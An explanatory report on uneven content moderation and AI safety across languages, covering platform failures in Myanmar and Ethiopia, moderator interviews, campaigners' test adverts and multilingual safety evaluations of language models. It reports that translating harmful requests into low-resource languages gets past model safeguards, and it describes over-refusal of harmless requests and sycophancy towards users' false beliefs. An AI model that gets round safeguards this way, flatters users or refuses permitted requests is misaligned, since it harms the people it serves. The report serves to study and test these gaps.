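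The activists also cite publishers of false information in Myanmar who said that more than 90% of their views in 2022 came from Facebook's recommendations. This suggests that ranking mattered a lot, but the publishers chose what to disclose, and the figure is from five years after the attacks on the Rohingya. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure the effect of ranking for its 2026 study but gave up after months because the platforms released too little data.

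A ranking system that rewards anger can spread hate in any language, including English, but missing language tools make the problem worse. In 2018 Facebook began using software to limit the spread of violent posts and comments in Myanmar while reviewers checked them. It could not do this in a language for which it had no working classifier, so its ranking system would treat hateful posts in that language like any others.

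### What disclosure would have revealed

Different information would have exposed the gap in each case.

| | Useful information | When the public learned of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers, and the share of user reports that anyone read | 2018, from journalists and investigators |
| Ethiopia | The languages with a working hate speech classifier | 2021, from disclosed documents |
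| Israel and Palestine | Wrongful removals and missed violations in Arabic, by dialect, and in Hebrew | 2022, from BSR, without the rates |

Myanmar had one reviewer for 1.2 million users, a ratio that would have been alarming even without knowing the volume of posts or the reviewer's hours. For Ethiopia, it would have been enough to disclose whether moderation covered each type of harm in each language.

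Staff numbers and lists of tools would have been misleading for Israel and Palestine. Arabic had a classifier and Hebrew did not, so Arabic speakers would have seemed better protected. Only rates of both wrongful removals and missed violations would have shown that they were also losing more legitimate posts. Platforms would need to report those rates separately for Palestinian Arabic, because good results in other dialects could make the average look better.

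Activists in Myanmar learned privately in May 2014 that Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking reviewer, and their complaints achieved little. If Facebook had published that number, it might still not have acted, but journalists, investors and governments would have had a chance to apply pressure three years before the army's operations.

In 2018, BSR recommended that Facebook publish a regular enforcement report for Myanmar or the Burmese language, covering how common harmful content was and how quickly Facebook found it. Local groups also wanted the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers and their response times. BSR suggested that the report could be a pilot for other countries and languages. Facebook agreed that publishing more data was valuable. EU law now requires Facebook to count its reviewers for Estonian, but in 2026 Human Rights Myanmar still found no country-specific data on harmful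 content or the effectiveness of moderation in Myanmar.

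## Interviews, surveys and test adverts in under-served languages

Some researchers have studied moderation in under-served languages without waiting for violence or leaked documents. They interviewed moderators, surveyed users and compared how people judge a post and its translation. Campaigners also submitted adverts that broke platforms' rules to see whether the platforms would approve them.

### How moderation works in four languages

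The broadest of these studies comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil, and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages of the Andes. They interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company policy staff, academics and content creators. They held roundtables with 39 language technology specialists and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

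In each language, the interviews revealed a different mismatch between moderators and posts.

| | Who reviewed posts | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Contractors' staff in Tunisia and Morocco | Moderators also received posts from the Gulf and other regions whose dialects they knew less well |
| Kiswahili | Contractors' staff in Kenya, mostly Kenyans | Few moderators came from Tanzania, which has the most Kiswahili speakers |
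| Tamil | People hired for their English | Some posts arrived machine-translated into English, with no mention of the original language |
| Quechua | Contractors' staff in Peru, who also reviewed Spanish posts | A few moderators covered varieties that differ greatly from one another |

Contractors in Kenya hired moderators locally to avoid arranging visas. A count of moderators would not reveal this language mismatch, as with Arabic dialects at Meta.

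The rules also caused problems. Meta, X and YouTube apply broadly the same rules worldwide, which makes the rules easier for moderators to learn and harder for governments to influence. But Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American rules did not mention it. One company translated its rules from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. Former moderators said they left some harmful posts online because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent in the rules.

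TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not. Local rules can suppress speech that challenges local norms. Moderators also told the researchers that they often forgot which rules applied where.

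The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums assigns moderators to posts from their own country. Elswah and colleagues found that users liked this approach. However, the forum has only three million users, and the approach may not work for a platform with billions.

Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without a break. Their training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities.

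### What users reported

The researchers' local partners distributed the survey between April 2024 and March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) gives the number of respondents for Kiswahili, and the published percentages imply the numbers for the other three languages.

| | Respondents | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
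|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | 50% | 76% |

The figure for Maghrebi Arabic may be wrong. It implies that 46 people had content removed or restricted, but the percentages for a follow-up question asked only of those people imply 65 answers. That is also the number who supposedly had no content removed, so the researchers may have swapped "yes" and "no". If they did, the correct figure is 59%, slightly above Tamil's.

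Even if the percentages are correct, they describe only the people who answered, because the partners did not draw a random sample. People whose posts had disappeared may have been more willing to fill in a survey about moderation. Respondents also could not always know whether a platform had restricted a post or why, and some of the removals may have been justified.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret too. The researchers collected their data on Maghrebi Arabic during the war in Gaza, when many users in the region were posting about Palestine. Some of the Quechua respondents may post only in Spanish, so platforms may have removed Spanish posts rather than Quechua ones. In interviews, several Quechua speakers said they switched from Spanish to Quechua because platforms seldom moderated Quechua posts.

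Kiswahili speakers reported the fewest removals and the best results when they flagged harmful posts. This could mean that platforms made fewer mistakes in Kiswahili, or that they enforced their rules less. Kiswahili speakers were almost as likely as the other groups to worry about hate speech.

### Why moderation tools fail

*Think Outside the Data* examines the software behind these problems. Its researchers interviewed 22 specialists who build language tools or detect harmful content, mostly in the same four languages. Four of the specialists had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Mona Elswah worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies would be.

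#### Posts sent to the wrong people

*Think Outside the Data* reports that one company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand, partly because its language identification software worked poorly. The moderators labelled posts to train classifiers, so the classifiers could learn the moderators' mistakes. BSR saw the same risk with Meta's Arabic classifier.

The practice extends beyond these four languages. Diyi Liu, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told Al Jazeera Journalism Review that companies hire people in one South East Asian market and expect them to speak all the region's languages.

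#### Mixed languages and scripts

Many Tamil speakers write Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English, which is called Tanglish. North Africans do something similar with Arabic. Language identification tools often label such text as English because of its letters, or confuse Tanglish with mixtures of English and Kannada, another Indian language. Developers may have plenty of formal Tamil from government documents and literature but little of the Tamil that people type on Facebook.

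#### Tools designed around English

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into pieces called tokens. Common methods choose these pieces by how often characters appear together. This works well for English, which has short words and abundant data. Quechua packs much more meaning into each word. *Rimanqakuma*, which means "they will definitely speak", combines a root for speaking, a marker for the future and one for emphasis. If the software splits a word in the wrong places, the model has to learn from meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist said that a tokeniser based on the language's grammar had significantly improved results.

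Other tools reduce words to their roots, so "beautiful" and "beautify" both become "beauty". One such tool turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into a word for "sprout", and the classifier then didn't flag it.

Cultural assumptions also cause errors. A Swahili researcher found that Perspective API treated "fat" as an insult, as many Americans would, although it can be a compliment in parts of Africa. Perspective was the best classifier in every language in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, so a tool can outperform others and still make such mistakes.

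Some of the models the specialists described, such as XLM-R, are several years old. Newer models may handle these languages better, and the examples are useful for testing whether they do.

#### Unused local expertise

The Quechua linguist had contacted Google about building better data, and said the company proposed that the work be voluntary. Small companies said large platforms were interested in their tools and datasets only if these were free. University researchers had also lost access to the posts they needed, because X, Meta and Reddit restricted data collection and TikTok limited research access to the US and Europe.

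A classifier trained only on old posts could miss new abuse, because the words people use to incite hatred change. During Kenya's election violence of 2007–08, people used the Swahili word *madoadoa*, meaning "spots", to incite hatred. By the 2022 election, they were using words from a popular song instead. Local researchers had too little access to recent posts to track the change.

These interviews identify faults that engineers could investigate and fix. A regulator can't use the interviews to work out how much harmful content each fault lets through, or whether poor language identification matters more than a lack of reviewers.

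### Judging a post through translation

For the Mandarin study, *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the English versions Facebook had produced using Google Translate. They showed the originals to people in Taiwan and the translations to people in the United States, and asked both groups whether each post broke a platform's rules.

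| Meaning of the original | Google's translation | Which group found it worse |
|---|---|---|
| "You go die" | "Monkey" | Mandarin readers |
| "Devious woman" | "thief" | Mandarin readers |
| "Dead Chung's fans" | "Die loyal fans" | English readers |
| "Zhentou, they are hooligans when taking clothes off!" | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | Mandarin readers, but the difference could be chance |

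The first post seems to spell out an insult by sound, using a character that means "monkey". Google translated the character and lost the insult. The third translation sounded more threatening than the original did to native readers, so translation can lead to wrongful removals as well as missed abuse.

*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* also included five harmless posts to check whether people were paying attention. The researchers excluded anyone who said two or more of these posts broke the rules, which left 175 of 274 English readers and 88 of 100 Mandarin readers. The much higher exclusion rate among English readers suggests that many answered carelessly or misunderstood the question. The remaining groups may therefore not be comparable.

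A larger limitation is that the groups differed in nationality as well as in what they read. Americans and Taiwanese might disagree about an insult even with a perfect translation. The researchers had written accurate translations of all four posts but did not show them to participants. Showing them to a second group of Americans would have separated the effect of translation errors from that of cultural differences.

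Four borderline posts also can't establish how often translation changes a decision. None of the participants was reviewing posts as a trained moderator, and newer tools may translate these posts correctly. Still, the "Monkey" example shows that training alone would not solve the problem, since even an expert in Facebook's rules would have no reason to remove that word. The Tamil moderators described by Elswah and colleagues were even worse off because they did not know a post's original language, so they could not ask someone who spoke it for help.

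### Test adverts

Global Witness, a campaign group, tests moderation by submitting adverts that break a platform's rules. It waits for the platform to approve or reject them, then withdraws them before publication. Most of its tests used plainly worded text, often copied from real posts. The table shows results for Facebook.

| Country and year | Language | Content | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
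| Myanmar, 2022 | Burmese | Hate speech | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | Amharic | Hate speech | 14 | 14 |
| Kenya, 2022 | Swahili | Hate speech | 10 | 10 |
| Kenya, 2022 | English | Hate speech | 10 | 10, after edits |
| Norway, 2022 | Norwegian | Hate speech and false health claims, among others | 9 | 9 |
| Norway, 2022 | English | As above | 3 | 3 |
| United States, 2022 | English | Death threats | 10 | 9 |
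| United States, 2022 | Spanish | Death threats | 10 | 6 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | English | Hate speech | 10 | 9 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Afrikaans | Hate speech | 10 | 9 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Xhosa | Hate speech | 9 | 9 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Zulu | Hate speech | 9 | 9 |

The results for the first four countries and the United States come from Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023). The South African results come from a test that Global Witness (2023) ran with the Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law firm. TikTok and YouTube approved every advert in that test.

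#### Language or country?

Facebook approved all the English adverts in Kenya and Norway, and in the United States it approved more death threats in English than in Spanish. In its review of the 2022 tests, Global Witness argues that Meta puts more effort into protecting users in the United States, whatever their language. That may be right, but the tests differed in content. Global Witness used hate speech in Kenya, and death threats and false election claims in the United States, where Facebook may have had special election safeguards.

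One case from South Africa is clearer evidence that language affects moderation. Facebook rejected an advert in English and Afrikaans but approved the same advert in Xhosa and Zulu. The platform, country and message were the same in each language, but the comparison covers only one message.

In November 2024, Global Witness compared languages more systematically in Ireland, using 14 adverts with false claims about voting. *TikTok accused of failing to tackle election disinformation in Ireland* (Jones, 2024) reported that TikTok approved three in English and eight in Irish. TikTok's transparency report at the time listed 1,498 moderators for English and none for Irish. Unlike in the earlier tests, Global Witness had disguised some words with symbols to evade the moderation software.

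One would expect this result if Irish lacked protection, but 14 adverts are too few to be sure. If TikTok were equally likely to approve an advert in either language, a gap this large would still occur by chance in about one test in eight. TikTok replied that none of the adverts had appeared and that it had correctly rejected most of them at the first stage. Both statements fit the results, since it rejected 17 of the 28, but neither explains why it approved more adverts in Irish.

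#### When moderators know the language

In late 2023, Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre submitted ten adverts attacking women journalists, each in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. Meta and TikTok approved all 40. YouTube approved them too but restricted the audience for 21, and X halted only two, both in English.

TikTok said its software had correctly flagged the adverts, but a human reviewer had wrongly overruled it. It also said its moderators spoke all four languages. If so, TikTok's lists of staff and tools would have shown no gap in coverage of those languages. The approval of all 40 adverts looks more like the result of a faulty instruction or procedure than of unrelated mistakes, but TikTok did not publish the records that could confirm this.

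#### Meta's objections

Meta admitted it should not have approved the Amharic adverts. It pointed to its investments in Ethiopia and said it could review adverts again after publication. A week later, Global Witness submitted two more Amharic adverts, and Facebook approved both within hours. The 14 above include these two.

After the American tests, Meta objected that the samples were small and unrepresentative. Global Witness answered that it had submitted more than 100 adverts across its investigations, and that platforms should have caught such extreme examples easily. Sample size is the weaker objection when a platform approves every advert. The first 12 Amharic adverts were all approved, but they were not a random sample, because Global Witness had chosen some of the worst examples it could find. If they had been random, the true approval rate for Amharic hate speech submitted as adverts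 would very probably be above 70%.

It is also uncertain how much adverts reveal about ordinary posts. Global Witness argues that Facebook is even less likely to catch hate speech in ordinary posts, because the company says it holds adverts to a stricter standard. However, according to Global Witness' *'Now is the time to kill'*, all 12 of its Amharic examples had first appeared as Facebook posts that people had reported, and seven were no longer online. Facebook may therefore have removed some posts and later approved the same text in adverts. User reports probably helped with any removals, and an unpublished advert has no readers to report it. The adverts were also images of text, which may be harder for software to read than typed posts.

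Results also change over time. Fortune (2024) reported that when Global Witness repeated its American election test in October 2024, the companies had improved since 2022, especially Facebook. TikTok and YouTube passed a British test that year, but Global Witness notes that YouTube had approved every false election advert in an Indian test, and TikTok had done so in an earlier Irish one.

### From a test to a measurement

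Kiswahili is the only language that the interviews, user survey and test adverts all covered. Interviewees said that Kenyans moderated most Tanzanian posts, survey respondents reported few removals, and Facebook approved all ten Swahili hate adverts in Kenya. Together, these findings suggest that platforms remove too little in Kiswahili, not that they moderate it unusually well. They do not show what share of hateful Kiswahili posts stays online.

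A larger advert test could measure how well advert review works in each language. As with recall, about 100 adverts per language would give an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, about 30 per language would probably detect a gap between languages as wide as the one between English and Irish, but distinguishing a 20% approval rate from a 30% one would take about 300 per language.

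More adverts would not help if testers kept choosing only the worst examples. They would need to:

- **Sample at random.** Testers should draw examples from a large collection of rule-breaking adverts in each language, covering mild and severe cases. To compare languages, they should also use matched messages that native speakers have translated and checked.
- **Include harmless adverts.** These would show how often the platform wrongly rejects adverts.
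- **Record the reason for each rejection.** In Kenya, Facebook first rejected the English adverts for bad grammar and profanity, then approved them after Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words. Counting those first rejections as detected hate speech would have been wrong.
- **Spread the adverts over many accounts and days.** In the American test with death threats, TikTok and YouTube suspended the accounts that Global Witness had used. Twenty adverts from one suspended account are closer to one decision than to twenty.

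The last condition is the hardest for outsiders to meet. In the American test with false election claims, Facebook's approval rate for the same ten Spanish adverts rose from 20% to 50% in two days. Global Witness had switched from an account outside the country to one inside it, so either the account or chance could explain the rise. Testing many accounts would settle the question, but Meta does not allow one organisation to create that many, and it banned those that Global Witness had used. A proper measurement would need the platform's cooperation or an order from a regulator.

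## Safety tests of AI models in different languages

Researchers don't need a regulator's order to test a chatbot. They can send it the same requests in several languages and compare the answers. Researchers who did this in 2023 found that the safeguards in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, were much weaker in some low-resource languages than in English.

Many studies have followed. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, selected 50 papers from about 1,500 and concluded that models still protect speakers of low-resource languages less well. Many of the papers tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Their test designs also differed, and a test's design can create or hide a gap between languages.

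### How to build a test

A test needs harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Researchers can write the requests in one language and translate them, or write new ones in each language.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses 500 prompts that the research team wrote in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, including 125 harmless ones. Native speakers then translated them into 12 South Asian languages, so a model's answers to the same prompt can be compared across languages.

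*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian, in 11 categories such as self-harm, radicalisation and illegal goods. These are probably closer than translated prompts to what people in Albania or Kosovo would type. But the only English versions are unedited machine translations, so a model's violation rate in Albanian would not show whether Albanian speakers were less well protected than English speakers.

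The Albanian prompts are in the standard language, without dialect or slang. They include no harmless requests for measuring over-refusal. The proposed scoring counts any refusal as safe, even when the prompt is written as if by a teenager who is thinking about self-harm and needs help. The paper explains how to test a model with the prompts but gives no results.

Translation models may refuse to translate a harmful request or may change its meaning, according to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026). In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. If a translation makes a request harmless but the test still labels it harmful, a model that answers it may wrongly look unsafe.

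A model can also look safe because it misunderstood the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models could state the aim of 99% of harmful requests in English but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. Yet their rate of harmful answers was lower in those four languages (53%) than in English (64%).

Having people judge thousands of answers in a dozen languages is expensive, so researchers usually have another AI model label the answers and ask people to check a sample. If that model is less accurate in Odia than in Hindi, its mistakes can look like a difference in safety between the two languages.

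### Twelve South Asian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri collected 60,000 answers from ten models. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

The 12.8% figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because it counts only prompts where all 12 labels match. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The paper also gives each model a consistency score, ranging from 58% to 85%. These scores must count partial agreement, since even the lowest is far above 12.8%.

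Errors in the test itself also reduce the number of perfect matches:

- Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28, or about 4%. At that rate, 38% of prompts would have at least one faulty translation among the 12.
- GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels at 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement. If the judge mislabelled only one answer in ten at random, a perfectly consistent model would still get 12 matching labels on just 28% of prompts.
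- The labels overlapped. The annotators' guidelines allowed a clear refusal of an unsafe request to count as "safe", but there was also a separate label for refusals. Identical refusals in Hindi and Odia could therefore count as inconsistent.

The share of unsafe answers, a more informative measure, was 1% for Grok-3, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 5% for Llama 4, 21% for GPT-4o mini, 46% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Qwen1.5 7B. The models refused and gave ambiguous answers more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi or Marathi. But the share of safe answers varied by around 17 points between languages and by 79 points between models, so the choice of model would have mattered more to an Odia speaker than switching to Hindi.

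### The joint test by national institutes

The most detailed comparison of human and automated judgments comes from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore. Institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards.

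People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not say which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English result.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, acceptability in English was about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. The models did worst at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers in this category were acceptable for at least one model.

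A third model also judged the answers. The table shows how often it disagreed with the human annotators.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

In some languages, the disagreement between judges was as large as the safety gap the institutes were trying to measure. The judge was often too lenient. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

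Japanese has far more digital text than Kiswahili, yet the automated judge disagreed with people much more often in Japanese. So testers cannot assume that an automated judge is reliable in a language just because the language has plenty of data. But most languages had only a few annotators, so the Japanese ones may have been stricter. The disagreement rate for Cantonese was low partly because the Cantonese prompts left out the category in which judges disagreed most.

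Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One prompt asked for help with an apparent breach of copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

The full report is from 2026, but Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a web page about the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), in February of that year. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models. The institutes also based their results on just one run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar answers.

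*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the institutes divided the work. Kenya's team labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter, but it did not choose the models or define the measures, and it had no documented right to repeat the test.

For their next joint exercise, on AI agents that carry out tasks, the institutes translated the prompts into eight languages. They used two judge models instead of one and had annotators record more about the quality of the output (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

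### Larger and newer models

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, provide evidence on official EU languages. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 languages. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had a violation rate of 0.6% in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter model had rates of 3.3% in English, 7.4% in Slovenian and 5.6% in Latvian.

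The researchers generated the prompts separately in each language, so some of these differences may exist because the prompts were harder in some languages than in others. But both models answered the same prompts, and the smaller one did far worse in Slovenian and Latvian.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested more recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They produced versions of 200 harmful English requests in 59 other languages and also made harmless requests with similar wording. The table shows six of the eight models.

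| Model | Violation rate, English | Violation rate, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo gave no harmful answers to requests in English but gave them to about one in seven translated requests, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. Qwen3.5 was almost equally safe in English and in translation. Llama gave harmful answers more often in English than in the other languages.

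The English figures come from only 200 requests, so Qwen's 0.5% represents a single answer. The researchers also reworded the requests while translating them, which may explain some of the differences. They repeated the test with 500 other requests. Olmo's violation rate was again higher outside English, rising from 2.8% to 10.7%, but Gemma's result reversed, with a lower rate in English (0.8%) than in other languages (3.2%). Gemma's gap therefore depends on which requests the tester chooses.

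Other models besides Llama also do worst in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) identifies 22 model configurations for which English was the least safe language. Models in the same family can also show different patterns. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the small Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

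Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced general terms in the prompts with the names of local groups, institutions and events. Most models then gave fewer harmful answers, but some failures appeared only with the local names, so a test using only translated prompts would have missed them.

### Refusing harmless requests

GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers in any language, but it refused nearly a third of the requests labeled harmless. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because fluent speakers who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

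Over-refusal varies by language too. In *IndicSafe*, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. *HealMed* (2026), which tested four commercial models on medical questions in nine languages, found far fewer refusals. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu (about eight of 400 questions). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

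*HealMed* counted only outright refusals, but a model can also answer while leaving out useful detail. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure this loss in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. They asked four open models, and copies of those models without the safety behaviour, harmless questions that sounded sensitive. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. Comparing two versions of the same model let the researchers separate the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language.

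Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. On two of the three question sets, most of the loss came from less practical or less complete answers rather than refusals. For Qwen3, the loss seemed small in some languages only because its safeguards often did not work in them. A regulator that looked only at over-refusal could mistake these failures for good performance.

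The researchers used a model to judge helpfulness, and users' preferences may differ from the model's. Even so, the results are a reason to check the quality of answers as well as the number of refusals.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also cause harm by endorsing a false or dangerous belief, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, using 1.1 million test items.

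For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, instead of having the models write answers. They then calculated which reply the model assigned a higher probability, averaging over each reply's tokens so that longer replies were not at a disadvantage.

All six models favoured the agreeing reply more often in five languages that were almost absent from their training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous subjects. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on topics such as illegal activities.

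Targeted training seems to help. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no gap between high-resource languages and a middle group that included Hindi and Tamil.

This method avoids the problem of judging garbled text, but it can't always distinguish sycophancy from confusion. A model that understood nothing might choose at random and favour the agreeing reply half the time, which could explain a rise towards 50%. Random choice would not explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics, though those could still be partly due to wording if the agreeing replies used more common phrases. The study therefore shows a clear difference in what models prefer, but not how often a Khmer speaker would receive a dangerous answer.

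### Does English safety training carry over?

Developers do most of their safety training in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, notes that safety training can become less effective in other languages, particularly lower-resource ones. Researchers disagree about how much less effective it becomes and why.

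#### Training experiments

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this directly by taking versions of Llama 3.1 whose safeguards others had disabled and training them to refuse harmful requests, using examples in either English or all 12 languages. The table shows the average violation rates in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
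|---|---|---|
| Safeguards disabled | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| Trained in English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Trained in 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original model | 18.5% | 4.4% |

The researchers concluded that English training alone is not enough. Their figures support this for the larger model, which still had a violation rate of 19.8% in Slovenian afterward. But most of the protection carried over, with English examples removing about 87% of violations in the larger model and 94% in the smaller one. In the smaller model, English examples worked better than examples in all 12 languages.

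Two features of the experiment make the results hard to interpret. Meta had already given the original models safety training, so the English examples may have reactivated old safeguards in other languages instead of creating new ones. The 12-language training set was 12 times as large as the English one, so the model trained on it may have benefited from the extra examples as well as the extra languages.

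The smaller model succeeded, but after English training it often replied in the wrong language to people who wrote in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. A refusal in English may prevent harm, but it's of little use to someone who can't read English.

Other experiments suggest that protection carries over to new languages better when training covers several languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that multilingual training improved safety almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those it included. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Qwen3-8B had a violation rate of 23% on one multilingual test after training only on high-resource languages, higher than when the researchers added other languages.

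#### Inside the models

Researchers can also examine how a model represents harmful requests. The model internally represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists for harmful English prompts and subtract the average for harmless English prompts. The result, *r*(English), is a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. The same calculation with Swahili prompts gives *r*(Swahili).

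*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argued that such directions work in much the same way across languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, disagree. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and calculated how much of the English direction remained in each language:

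*retained share = [r(English) · r(Swahili)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)]*

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean the English signal was present at full strength. For Swahili in Llama, the share is 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or 27%. In almost every other case, the share was below 10% and sometimes negative.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) also found that models refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the refusal rate fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models still had an internal signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher on this signal than a harmless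 one more than 85% of the time, but the signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal.

Both studies can be largely right, because a weak signal can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This does not explain the negative shares, such as −7% for Amharic in Llama, where harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The difference may arise because Aziz and colleagues calculated their direction from ten languages instead of English alone and, for Llama, from an earlier layer.

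*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions taken from languages in which a model is already fairly safe worked broadly in other languages, but those from languages with very weak safeguards did not.

The disagreement matters for developers because strengthening an existing signal should be easier than teaching a model to recognise harm from scratch. Aziz and colleagues adjusted the signal using just 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, but many harmful requests still got through.

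### Which gaps are well established

The strongest evidence is for low-resource languages in open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 or earlier. Separate teams found large gaps using different prompts and judges. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the 44-point fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues found. Their automated judge matched human judgments on 92.5% of a 600-answer sample, and it was more likely to record a refusal that had not happened than to miss a real one. The models also refused fewer than 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were not refusing at random.

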